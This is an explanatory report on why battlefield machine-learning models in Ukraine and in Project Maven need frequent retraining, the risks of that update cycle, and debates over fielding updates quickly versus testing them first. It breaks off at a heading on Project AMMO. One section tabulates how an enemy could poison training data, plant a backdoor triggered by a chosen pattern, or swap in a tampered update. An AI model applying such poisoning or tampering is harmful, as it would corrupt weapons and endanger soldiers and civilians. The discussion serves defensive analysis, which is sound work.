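# Why battlefield machine learning needs constant updates, and the security exposure this creates

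## How a battlefield model is trained, fielded and updated

Battlefield machine learning uses programs trained on examples to perform tasks in drones, sensors and military software. Armed forces use these programs to find vehicles in video, steer drones when satellite navigation fails and recognise aircraft by sound. The examples come from a particular place, season and enemy, and the programs make more mistakes when any of these changes. Armed forces therefore keep gathering new examples and sending out updated versions. The updates keep the software accurate, but they also require data and software to pass through many people and communication links, and an enemy who reaches any of them can do damage.

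### Training and use

Such a program is usually called a model. Its behaviour comes from numerical settings called weights, which the computer adjusts during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. In the common method for sound detection, described by the Institute of Acoustics (2022), a British professional body, people label many recordings that they know contain the target sound, and the computer trains on these together with recordings that do not contain it. The computer predicts whether a recording contains the sound, compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the weights slightly so that its next prediction is closer. It does this repeatedly across the whole collection.

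The weights no longer change once training ends. The device runs new input through them to produce an answer, such as "tank" or "truck". The fielded model, meaning the version running on equipment in use, will therefore make the same mistake on the same input until someone replaces the model.

Retraining a model means adjusting its weights with new examples to make a new version, and it happens somewhere other than on the drone. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, refers to systems that learn from each operation. Like some other descriptions of military AI, this suggests that the systems learn on their own, but in the upgrades the study describes, engineers retrain the models on recent data from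 the front.

A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has no label to correct it, and it lacks the computing power to retrain its model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from the American government laboratory Sandia, note that training requires high-performance machines, while the finished model often has to run on a small low-power computer. To make it fit, developers store each weight less precisely (for example, as an 8-bit whole number instead of the 32 bits used in training) or remove weights that contribute little. Because these changes can slightly reduce accuracy, someone has to test the smaller model too.

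### What armed forces use models for

Automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. In Ukraine it often comes on a small computer with a camera, the size of a bar of soap, that a manufacturer bolts onto a drone. One such module, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, using a model its makers trained on open-source data. CSIS puts the typical recognition range in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 metres in earlier systems.

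Other models help a drone navigate without satellite signals. Drones need them because of electronic warfare, which is the jamming, deceiving or intercepting of radio and navigation signals. A long-range drone can compare what its camera sees with satellite images and terrain data that its crew loaded before take-off. On short-range attack drones, a guidance module steers the final approach once the pilot has picked a target, so jamming near the target no longer stops the attack. People CSIS interviewed in several Ukrainian units and companies agreed that this raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, though these figures are practitioners' estimates, not trial results.

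*What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025), an explainer from the US defence information centre DSIAC, defines acoustic detection as using the sound of a drone's motors and blades to work out its type and location. The method is most useful at low altitude, where the curve of the Earth hides aircraft from radar. It has spread beyond Ukraine. The Lithuanian defence ministry announced in October 2026 that it was fielding a Ukrainian acoustic network, according to *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026).

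A fourth use is analysing drone video, of which there is far more than people can watch. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence uses models to rank live feeds by how much is happening in them and to search high-altitude or blurred footage for objects that a tired analyst would miss.

The last use is staff work, where language models, which developers train on very large bodies of text, can summarise, translate and answer questions. The closest Ukrainian example in CSIS's study is Griselda, which transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts names and places from thousands of chat messages a day. Its founder estimates that it removes 99% of the human labour. CSIS classes Griselda's methods as natural language processing, the wider field that includes language models.

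This work was still small in scale in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, while building nearly 2 million drones in total. A companion study, CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, describes most uses as experimental and supporting human decisions.

### The update cycle

The update cycle consists of collecting data, labelling it, retraining, testing, delivering the new version and observing how it performs. It must be repeated because battlefield data changes. In early 2022 the Avengers, the Ukrainian defence ministry team that builds models for video, trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian columns were moving. When the Russians withdrew from the north, the columns disappeared from the roads, and the useful footage came from drones instead, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. This is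 an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The old models lost much of their value, and the team had to start collecting data again.

Drones, fixed cameras, microphones and soldiers at the front send tens of terabytes of data a day to Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map. Companies add recordings from their own systems or from social media.

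Labelling happens in the rear and takes a lot of time, because someone has to mark and name each vehicle in each picture. The ministry did not have enough people, so volunteers and private firms did much of the work. The Avengers wrote common rules to keep the labels consistent across seasons and image qualities.

The Avengers let vetted companies retrain models inside a protected ministry environment. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flight altitude and train on that portion without taking the rest away. Ukrainian developers prefer several small models, each for one kind of footage, to a single large one. They have found the small models more accurate, and these are also quicker to retrain. Many developers also start from open-source models and code, which saves money and brings outsiders' work into the update cycle.

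A model can score well on its training examples and badly on everything else, so it has to be tested on pictures that weren't used to train it. The Avengers keep a separate validation dataset for this. For a model meant to find a certain tank, the dataset includes that tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net.

The way an update is delivered depends on the equipment. A sensor with a permanent data link can download its new version, perhaps after checking the file's cryptographic signature. A drone module without such a link can be updated only when somebody connects it to a computer at a factory, depot or workshop.

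Ukrainian firms keep engineers in workshops near the front line or inside military units, some of them in repair vans. These engineers watch their systems perform and hear complaints directly from the crews. The firms use what the engineers learn to decide what data to collect next.

### Zvook, from the first recording to the remote upgrade

Zvook (Ukrainian for "sound") is a network of listening stations that detects low-flying missiles, drones and aircraft. Pavlo Tsiupka, the head of an engineering firm, conceived it at the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022. He built the stations with soldiers of the 125th Territorial Defence Brigade, and Respeecher, a start-up better known for cloning actors' voices, provided the model. At each station a curved dish focuses sound on a microphone. In the team's early accounts, the sound went to several processing centres. By 2024 a computer beside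 the dish processed it. *Arcani plans to test HARK acoustic sensor in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites the company's description of a microcomputer that can run machine-learning algorithms. If the model runs at the station, each new version has to be installed at every station.

At first, the hard part was collecting training recordings. The founders told Ekonomichna Pravda (*Hear and destroy*, 2023) that they began with recordings from the internet, mostly phone videos of missiles passing close overhead. A distant missile sounds different through a good microphone, and early versions of the model were right only about half the time. The stations could have supplied better recordings, but picking the overflights out of the stream automatically required a model that already recognised them. Marian Sulym, the soldier who ran the hardware side, called this a vicious circle, which took four months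 to break.

Staff at a commercial company, Label Your Data, spent hundreds of hours labelling the recordings by hand. Enemy aircraft make up about 0.1% of what the microphones pick up, and the rest is wind, traffic, chainsaws and farm animals. The model needs examples of these harmless sounds too. An early version misclassified mooing cows as a missile. The team could find very few recordings of cows, and correcting the error took a month.

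The team admitted that it did little testing. Sulym said that there was no time to sit in the laboratory while missiles were falling, and that some equipment passed its tests but failed once it was in place, requiring a 300 km round trip to repair. Observation was more thorough, with two soldiers spending long hours listening to the stations' recordings and telling the developers what was wrong.

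The cycle is much faster now. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then it upgrades the software of all stations remotely. CSIS does not say how long the labelling, training and testing take after collection, or how a station checks what it receives. A retailer's listing on Flash Army also advertises over-the-air software updates for a newer, short-range Zvook sensor, though a sales page is weak evidence of how the army uses it.

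A CSIS study that runs to the end of 2024 reports that Zvook covers about 20,000 square kilometres, that its detections take up to 12 seconds to appear in Delta, and that its false-positive rate is 1.6%. The last two figures date from July 2024 or earlier, because they appeared that month in an Economist article, which the news site Charter 97 reposted as *The Economist: Ukraine Uses New Tech To Defend Its Airspace*. The article attributes the 1.6% to Sulym, by then the head of Zvook, so it is the maker's own number. He had said in the earlier interview that false positives no longer happened. The network had roughly 270 stations at the time of the article, up from about 40 at the end of 2022.

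Neither account explains what the 1.6% is a percentage of, and the answer greatly changes what the figure means. If 100 out of 100,000 sound snippets contained a real target, in line with the team's 0.1%, a model that raised a false alarm on 1.6% of the harmless snippets would produce about 1,600 false alarms and at most 100 true ones. No air-defence crew would tolerate that for long. The figure more plausibly means that 1.6% of alerts are false. Zvook also sends Delta users a nine-second clip with each detection, so that a person can listen before acting. The 1.6% does not measure how many real targets the stations miss.

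Zvook's coverage is even less clear. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a note from NATO's assistance mission compiled from press reports with the help of AI tools, says Zvook covers 5% of Ukraine's territory, about 30,000 square kilometres. Euromaidan Press' *Zvook covers Ukraine’s skies for under €50 million* says it covers the whole country below 1,000 metres. Part of the confusion may come from Sky Fortress, a much larger Ukrainian network of about 14,000 sensors, which Lithuania is fielding. Some writers treat Zvook as an earlier name for Sky Fortress, but The Economist and NSATU describe two separate systems. The figure of 20,000 square kilometres for the end of 2024 is safer.

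### The attack surface of the cycle

An attack surface is the sum of the points at which an enemy could enter, alter or read a system. For an ordinary weapon, these are mostly in the weapon and its communications. A model adds the places where its data and weights come from. Smith and Ingram trace an AI system from data labelling through to operation and find an additional attack surface at every phase. Zvook's attack surface would include the mobile-phone masts that carry many of its stations, the telecoms company that maintains them, the labelling firm, Respeecher's computers and the channel for remote upgrades. Stations near the front are often hidden in the grass, where an enemy patrol could pick one up.

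At each point in the cycle, an enemy might want to corrupt, block or copy something. Corrupting the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called data poisoning. The table below omits evasion, which means fooling a finished model through its inputs, because it requires no access to the cycle. The entries describe what access would allow, whether or not it is easy to get.

| Step | What an enemy would have to reach | Corrupt | Block | Copy |
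|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | The sensors, the scene in front of them, or the link that carries recordings home | Stage scenes or insert false recordings | Jam the link or destroy sensors | Intercept recordings |
| Label | The labelling firm, its staff or its files | Attach wrong labels | Delete or lock the files | Take the labelled dataset |
| Retrain | The training computers, or the outside code and models that developers build on | Alter data, code or weights | Shut the computers down | Take the weights |
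| Test | The validation dataset and the test results | Make a bad version pass | Hold up the approval of a good one | Learn which cases the model gets wrong |
| Deliver | The update server, the data link or a technician's laptop | Substitute an altered version, if the device accepts it | Jam the link, so that the old version stays in use | Intercept the new version |
| Observe | The device in the field, or the reports that come back from it | Send false reports of errors or successes | Cut the reports off | Extract the model from a captured device |

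## Three views on how often to update

People who build, buy, test and study military AI disagree about how often to update it. Some want new versions in use within days, and others want someone to check every version before it reaches a weapon. A third group thinks armed forces should avoid depending on frequent updates.

Few people hold any of these views in its pure form. Most of those who come close were writing about a broader subject, such as procurement or the future of command, so this report sometimes infers their views on how often to update.

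### Update within days

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened his country's combat footage to allied companies that train models for drones. StartupCafe's *Ucraina va oferi date reale de război startup-urilor de apărare* reports his statement that Ukraine has to beat Russia in every technology cycle. The collection includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*, the datasets are constantly updated, so companies can train on current conditions at the front. In September the ministry extended access to British firms through the Avengers AI Labs platform, as Livingstone reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026).

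Updates are urgent because Russian units keep changing their camouflage and decoys. CSIS concluded from its interviews that target-recognition models "require continuous, real-world data updates to maintain accuracy". Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, told the analyst Kirichenko (2025) that poorly trained build-your-own drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed there. Kirichenko concludes that AI targeting succeeds only when developers test and train it with real users in combat.

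The United States has made speed official policy. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy. Under the heading "Speed Wins", its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. In remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would now treat such barriers as operational risks rather than bureaucratic inconveniences.

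In the strategy, Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. That wording fits commercially available general-purpose models, which staff officers might use to summarise reports or draft plans, rather than the models used on drones. He gave no number of days for retrained target-recognition or sound-detection models, but asked for feedback from users "within days not years" and for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

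The unclassified text does not discuss corrupted training data or tampered updates. Hegseth also does not define "alignment", which in AI research usually means whether a system pursues what its developers or users intend. His sentence about risk therefore expresses a general preference for speed, and is not evidence that the department weighed the danger of a compromised update and found it small.

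The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, belongs in this camp mainly because of Project AMMO, its effort to speed up retraining for the Navy's underwater drones.

These officials say little about why speed should take priority over caution, but an example with invented numbers shows how the argument could go. Suppose a brigade launches 100 attack drones a day and 80 hit their targets. The Russians then fit their trucks with a new screen, the drones' model stops recognising many of the trucks, and hits fall to 60. Engineers retrain the model, which should bring hits back to 80, but testing it properly would take two weeks.

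If the new version is sound, the brigade loses 20 hits a day by waiting, or 280 in all. If it is faulty and the brigade installs it at once, the drones might hit nothing for three days, until the crews notice and put the old version back, and the brigade would lose 180 hits. With a one-in-fifty chance of a fault, the brigade loses an average of about 4 hits by installing at once and about 274 by waiting.

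On this reasoning, an outdated model harms the brigade every day, while a bad update is only a possibility. Updates also repair weaknesses. If the enemy has found a paint pattern that hides trucks from the model, retraining may be the only way to recognise them again, and two weeks of testing let the enemy use the paint for two more weeks. A one-way attack drone flies once, so a fault on board affects only that flight. The drones are also cheap. Lyuba Shipovich of the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas told Kirichenko that adding AI targeting to one can cost as little as $25.

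### Check every update first

Someone who wants checks first would question the one-in-fifty figure, because nobody knows how often new versions are faulty until somebody has tested a good number of them. Retraining can change weights throughout a model, so a version that has learned to see past the new screens may have become worse at something else, such as telling a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one of the same make. Each version is in this sense a new system whose behavior its makers only partly know.

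The three days are also doubtful. Crews soon notice drones that hit nothing, but they would be much slower to notice a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a chosen pattern is in view. The enemy would choose which day to show the pattern.

Fleet size also matters. If fifty brigades install the same version, waiting and a fault each do fifty times as much harm, so the comparison of averages does not change, but a fault now affects every brigade at once. An army can cope when one brigade in fifty has three bad days. It could lose a lot of ground if all fifty had the same three bad days during an enemy attack. Drones' short lives do little to reduce this risk, because next week's drones leave the workshop with the same file.

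Some errors are too serious to measure by counting hits. Mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle is worse than missing a target, which is one reason weapons lawyers ask whether a retrained model needs a new legal review.

Much of the recent criticism of the Pentagon's strategy comes from people who like its aims. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, welcomes the removal of old barriers to adoption but asks "whether the department can evaluate what it deploys before it deploys it". It starts with Operation Epic Fury, an American campaign of 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Central Command used the language model Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A fault in the version running that day could have affected any of those targets.

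The article is mostly about capacity. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* also describes a sharp reduction in the testing of major weapons. Certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and a model that took that long would miss the 30-day deadline by at least 11 months. In 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and no later test results are public, so nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed.

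The article also argues that an army that skips the checks to update faster could end up with a current model that its soldiers ignore. Operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and they work around systems they don't trust.

Security officials have their own reasons for caution. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* covers a speech by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expects autonomous weapons to become a "key and essential part of everything we do". The article describes securing and controlling their software as an equally consequential challenge.

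The White House has endorsed both speed and checks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for rapid deployment, again allowing about a month to field new models. According to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it also set a standard that AI be secure, "tested before deployment", monitored in use and easy to cut off when something goes wrong. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence 120 days to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. That period ended in early October. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum named no office to do the checking and directed no money to it.

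One weakness in this case is that the critics mainly worry about general-purpose language models. They describe the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years as doing one task and staying fixed, but target recognition in Ukraine does not work that way. Narrow models are also easier to check. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, points out that people can in principle verify whether a classifier identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it did not. It is harder to tell whether a language model's account of a battle, or its plan for the next one, is reliable. So the argument for long checks is strongest for the language models to which Hegseth attached his 30-day deadline, and weaker for a small model on a drone.

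### Depend less on updates

Both camps assume that a sound new version would bring the hits back to 80 and keep them there. Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech give reasons to doubt this. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) applies the economics of technology to military AI, as did their shorter essay for the Brookings Institution, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

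They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, as a model does when it labels an array of pixels "tank". Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, for example whether destroying a truck justifies the risk to a house beside it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which raises the value of data and judgment, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. War offers poor conditions for both data and judgment. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* contrasts the common standards and stable institutions of commerce with the violence and unpredictability of combat.

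The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how clear the goal is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Automatic target recognition often belongs in the top right-hand cell because its goal is clear enough but its data is unreliable. Under those conditions, a machine will act on its mistakes efficiently.

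Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". In the example of the trucks, the Russians could fit a different screen soon after the new version arrives, and the hits would fall again. A screen may well cost less than a round of collection, labelling and retraining. They also expect adversaries to poison the data and training of AI systems. In their 2022 abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict that data and judgment will become "attractive targets". An army that retrains constantly would then rely on the data its enemy has most reason to corrupt.

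Goldfarb and Lindsay do not say how often anyone should update a model. The case for fewer updates is an application of their argument, and a reader could accept all their premises and conclude instead that an army needs more engineers at the front. One passage in the 2020 essay even supports that conclusion, since they expect people to "constantly reconfigure and repair complex AI systems" and want the junior soldier of the future to be a talented hacker.

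OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, has collected 2 million hours of it since 2022, according to Kirichenko. But nearly all of that footage shows how the enemy looked before its latest change. In the first week after the new screens appear, when the brigade most wants a new version, there might be a dozen usable pictures of them. Footage also comes only from places where someone has a working sensor. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) lists sensor availability among the sources of bias in military data, and notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces.

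People who accept this reasoning can respond by giving models only the tasks that change slowly. Some of the modules that Ukrainian companies add to drones should go out of date more slowly than others. For example, a guidance module that follows whatever object the pilot has marked doesn't have to recognise tanks as their appearance changes. Danylo, a drone pilot with Ukraine's 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, wants roughly this division of work, though for moral reasons. He told Kirichenko that AI can assist with targeting, but only after a human has identified the threat.

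However, a narrow task can still change. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* recounts that Project Maven began with the narrow job of detecting and classifying objects in drone video. That job changes whenever the enemy's vehicles do. Ukrainian engineers like small models partly because they are quick to retrain, so their view on updates is as close to Fedorov's as to Goldfarb and Lindsay's.

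The other response is to make models so general that they rarely need retraining. A model trained on vehicles in every season, under every known kind of cover and from every angle might recognise a truck behind a screen that was not in its training data. The general-purpose models now on sale are poor evidence for this idea, because their makers replace them every few months and they are far too large for the cheap chips on small drones.

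Later writers have questioned whether armies can keep prediction and judgment apart. According to an article on CSIS's Nuclear Network site, the line between machines that analyse and people who decide will become increasingly blurred. The pace of Operation Epic Fury shows why. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and even with many officers working in parallel, a ranked list produced that fast will shape what they think is worth striking. If so, an outdated model also harms the judgments that were supposed to stay human.

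### Speed and checking in current practice

Armed forces have already made some of these choices through the way they buy weapons. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, another article from the Army War College, compares three models of adoption. Western forces put oversight and technical quality first and typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment. Russia sends weapons into combat early and corrects them there. Ruzic's main example of this is the Lancet attack drone, whose maker, ZALA, responds to operators' complaints within weeks. Ruzic thinks China is combining Western technology with Russian speed, though he infers this from outward signs because Chinese procurement is largely closed to foreigners.

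He treats Ukraine's wartime system as a separate case. Other countries can copy parts of it, such as placing engineers with the troops, but they can't reproduce the threat to national survival that makes Ukrainians tolerate the risks.

Ruzic strongly favors fast updates and regards slow review as a danger in itself. He cites two articles by Wang Ronghui in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military newspaper, on what Wang calls dissipative warfare, a strategy of wearing down an enemy's military, political and economic systems by creating disorder in them. In Ruzic's interpretation, Wang sees the delays that Western forces accept for human review and certification as an opportunity to attack.

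His comparison has less to do with retraining than it first appears, because it sets the five to ten years it takes to create a new weapon against the weeks it takes to modify an existing one. The Lancet upgrades he lists are mostly better antennas, warheads and video links. The 77.7% hit rate he reports for the drone is a Russian claim, and no part of it can be traced to updated models. He also concedes that reliability suffers under the Russian approach and that secrecy hides the failure rates. This is a serious gap, because without those rates no one can replace the invented one in fifty with a real number.

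Ruzic's recommendations are more moderate than his verdict. He wants ethical review boards for battlefield trials to decide within 72 hours instead of six months, and he would accept weapons that meet 70–80% of the technical requirement. He would keep the checks but make them much shorter. Someone from the second camp could accept this if three days were enough to find the important faults.

### Five questions of fact

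Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many missed targets are worth one strike on a civilian. Most of it depends on facts that people can investigate:

1. **How fast do fielded models go out of date?** The brigade in the example lost 20 hits a day almost overnight. If accuracy usually slips over a year, two weeks of testing cost very little.
2. **Can an enemy corrupt the retraining data?** The one in fifty stood for any kind of fault. An enemy who can plant examples in the data could raise those odds and decide when the fault shows itself.
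3. **Can armed forces protect the delivery of updates?** A fast channel to every drone is a great asset as long as only its owner can use it.
4. **What does the enemy learn from captured drones and shared datasets?** Frequent updates shorten the useful life of a stolen model, but they also require more people to handle fresh data.
5. **Can checks keep pace?** If testers can find most serious faults in a day, the first two camps have little left to argue about. If they need months, an army at war will have to send out some versions that nobody fully understands, or find ways to fight with old ones.

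## How quickly fielded models go out of date

The best evidence of how quickly a model goes out of date would be a decay curve, a record of how one unchanged model performs on fresh battlefield data week after week. Few decay curves from combat are public. Armies have good reason to keep theirs secret, because a dated curve would show the enemy which of its tricks had worked. Most published figures compare a model's accuracy in two places or two kinds of weather, or give the time an army needs to replace a model. These figures show that accuracy can fall a long way, but not how often it does.

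### Three kinds of distribution shift

In the notation used here, x is a model's input, such as a picture from a drone's camera, and y is the correct answer, such as "tank", "truck" or "nothing". P(x) is the probability of receiving a particular kind of picture. P(y) is the probability of each answer before looking at the picture, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the picture. A recognition model learns to estimate P(y|x) from examples. Statisticians name the kinds of distribution shift after which of these probabilities changes.

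Covariate shift is a change in inputs between training and use, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. A tank in snow is still a tank, but a model trained on summer footage may misidentify it because few of its training images showed snow. An army can also cause covariate shift by fitting its drones with a new camera. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a hospital case in which new software formats patients' records differently and a diagnostic model misinterprets them, although the information is the same.

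Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a hypothetical detector finds 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of harmless objects for vehicles. If 100 of the 1,000 objects in an area are military vehicles, the detector raises 90 correct alerts and 9 false ones. If the enemy then withdraws most of its vehicles, leaving 10 in every 1,000 objects, the detector raises 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones. More than half the alerts are now wrong, although the detector's error rate for each class is unchanged.

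Engineers can sometimes deal with this without retraining the model, by changing how confident it must be before it raises an alert. Garry Floyd, then deputy chief of Project Maven, described such a control in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). Some operators might want only detections with at least 80% confidence, while others might go down to 20% to catch objects a person would miss.

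In concept shift, or changed meaning, P(y|x), the probability of a label given a picture, changes, so the same picture now needs a different label. This happens when an army captures enemy tanks and uses them itself. Adding new pictures is then not enough, because the old ones have labels that are now wrong, and someone has to correct or remove them.

### Changes that an enemy makes on purpose

Hatherley also describes shifts that come from people's behaviour. For example, when a celebrity falls ill with a rare disease, more patients ask about it, and a diagnostic model receives a different mix of cases. Unlike those patients, soldiers who hide from a drone are often trying to fool the model. Netting and paint change how a vehicle looks and so shift P(x). New equipment does the same, since the training data contains no pictures of a vehicle that entered service last week.

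Decoys change P(y|x). Both armies in Ukraine frequently set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to CSIS. Suppose there is one inflatable for every real tank and the two look identical to a drone's camera. The probability that such a picture shows a real tank drops to one half, and retraining on those pictures cannot raise it. The army would need another sensor, such as a thermal camera that picks up a warm engine. CSIS credits AI software with detecting decoys that deceive people, but the software can only do this when the sensor picks up some difference between the decoy and the real thing.

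Suppose a detector finds 90% of bare vehicles and 40% of those under camouflage nets. When 10% of vehicles are under nets, it finds 85% of all vehicles. If the enemy then raises the share under nets to 60%, the detector finds only 60% of all vehicles. Engineers respond with a version that finds 80% of netted vehicles.

| | Vehicles under nets | Bare vehicles found | Netted vehicles found | All vehicles found |
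|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| After the nets spread | 60% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| After retraining | 60% | 90% | 80% | 84% |

The overall detection rate fell by 25 points because more vehicles now had nets, and the detector misses most vehicles with nets. Its detection rate for each kind of vehicle stayed the same. Each further 10-point rise in the share of vehicles with nets would lower the old version's overall rate by another 5 points, but the retrained version's by only 1. A team that tested the old version on its old validation pictures, 10% of them with nets, would still measure 85% and see no sign of a problem.

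The recovery to 84% assumes, among other things, that engineers can get enough pictures of netted vehicles, which the old detector is worst at finding. If they collect only what it detects, 40% of the vehicles in the new training data will be netted instead of 60%, and the best-hidden ones will mostly be missing. Somebody therefore also has to search the raw footage for vehicles the detector missed.

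The other assumption is that the new version still finds 90% of bare vehicles. Hatherley cites research by Shen and colleagues, who found that adding data to a training set can reduce overall accuracy. If the rate for bare vehicles slipped to 80%, the new version would find 80% of all vehicles, still far more than the old version's 60%. But if the enemy then took most of the nets off again, the new version would still find 80% while the old one would be back at 85%, which is a reason to keep old versions.

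The share of netted vehicles can also rise without anyone putting up a net, because the detector finds bare vehicles more often. Suppose there are 90 bare vehicles and 10 netted ones, and the army destroys every vehicle the detector finds. It destroys 81 bare vehicles and 4 netted ones, which leaves 9 bare and 6 netted. Nets now cover 40% of the survivors, and the detector will find only 70% of those survivors, down from 85% of the original vehicles.

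Seasons change gradually, and engineers can collect winter pictures in one year for use in the next. An enemy's changes are more likely to be sudden, such as when a supply depot delivers nets to a whole brigade, a commander orders every crew to use them, or a factory sends out a new vehicle in batches. Tricks that work also spread, because crews copy whatever helps nearby crews survive.

Whether the change is gradual or sudden matters for the dispute over testing. If the nets in the example spread evenly over ten months, the detector would lose 2.5 points a month, or little more than 1 point during a two-week test. If they all appeared in one night, it would be 25 points worse for the whole two weeks.

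### Evidence from Maven and the Avengers

Maven's first deployments show how quickly retraining can improve a model that is new to its surroundings. In December 2017, its software was identifying people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone over the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the software was right about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80% of the time after just over a week and a handful of software updates.

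Maven fielded its first algorithm in Africa Command and retrained it six times in five days. Floyd described the process to C4ISRNET. If the software mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the video frames just before and after the mistake. Staff sent these out of the theatre for relabelling, the developer retrained the model, and the new version was back in the field in about a day. Some of the labellers were young airmen waiting for their security clearances.

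These results support the case for updates within days. However, the first updates to a new model probably remove its most obvious mistakes, so later ones may bring smaller gains. The button also catches only the errors that an analyst notices, and a palm tree labelled as a person is easier to spot than a hidden truck with no label.

The clearest published drops in accuracy occurred when Maven was used in new places. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A Nordot account of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting says the AI's success rate at identifying tanks was about 60% in general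 but fell to 30% in snow.

The fall from 70% to 30% is larger than the one in the netting example, and it happened without any enemy action. But the review does not define a success, so it is unclear how many of the failures were missed people and how many were false alarms. The models were also unsuited to the Philippines when they arrived, much as a model can fail on the first day of snow, rather than becoming outdated there. These figures are good evidence that jumps can be large, but they don't show how often jumps occur in one place.

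Retraining can restore much of what a model has lost but still leave it with many faults. Saul David, reviewing Manson's book in *Literary Review*, writes that later upgrades to Maven helped the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers and air-defence radars. Yet long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *The Economist*'s review.

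CSIS reports that the Avengers' roadside-camera models became less useful once the Russian columns had gone, but it gives no accuracy figures, so the case doesn't show that the models themselves got worse. They may have recognised a truck on a road just as well as before, but there were few Russian trucks left on those roads. In the terms above, P(y) had changed at the cameras, and when the team turned to drone footage, P(x) changed as well. A more accurate model of roadside traffic would not have helped, because the task itself was out of date.

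The team later chose to use several small models, so each one handles a narrower range of inputs, and a change in one kind of footage affects only the model that handles it. But a narrow model has less other training to draw on when its own kind of footage changes. By choosing small models, the Avengers accepted frequent replacement but made each replacement quick.

Maven began similarly, with algorithms for different regions that operators could choose from a menu. In 2021–22 its staff cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to The Economist's review, which does not explain whether they merged or discarded the rest. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so nobody could have kept 1,500 of them current.

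### Project AMMO

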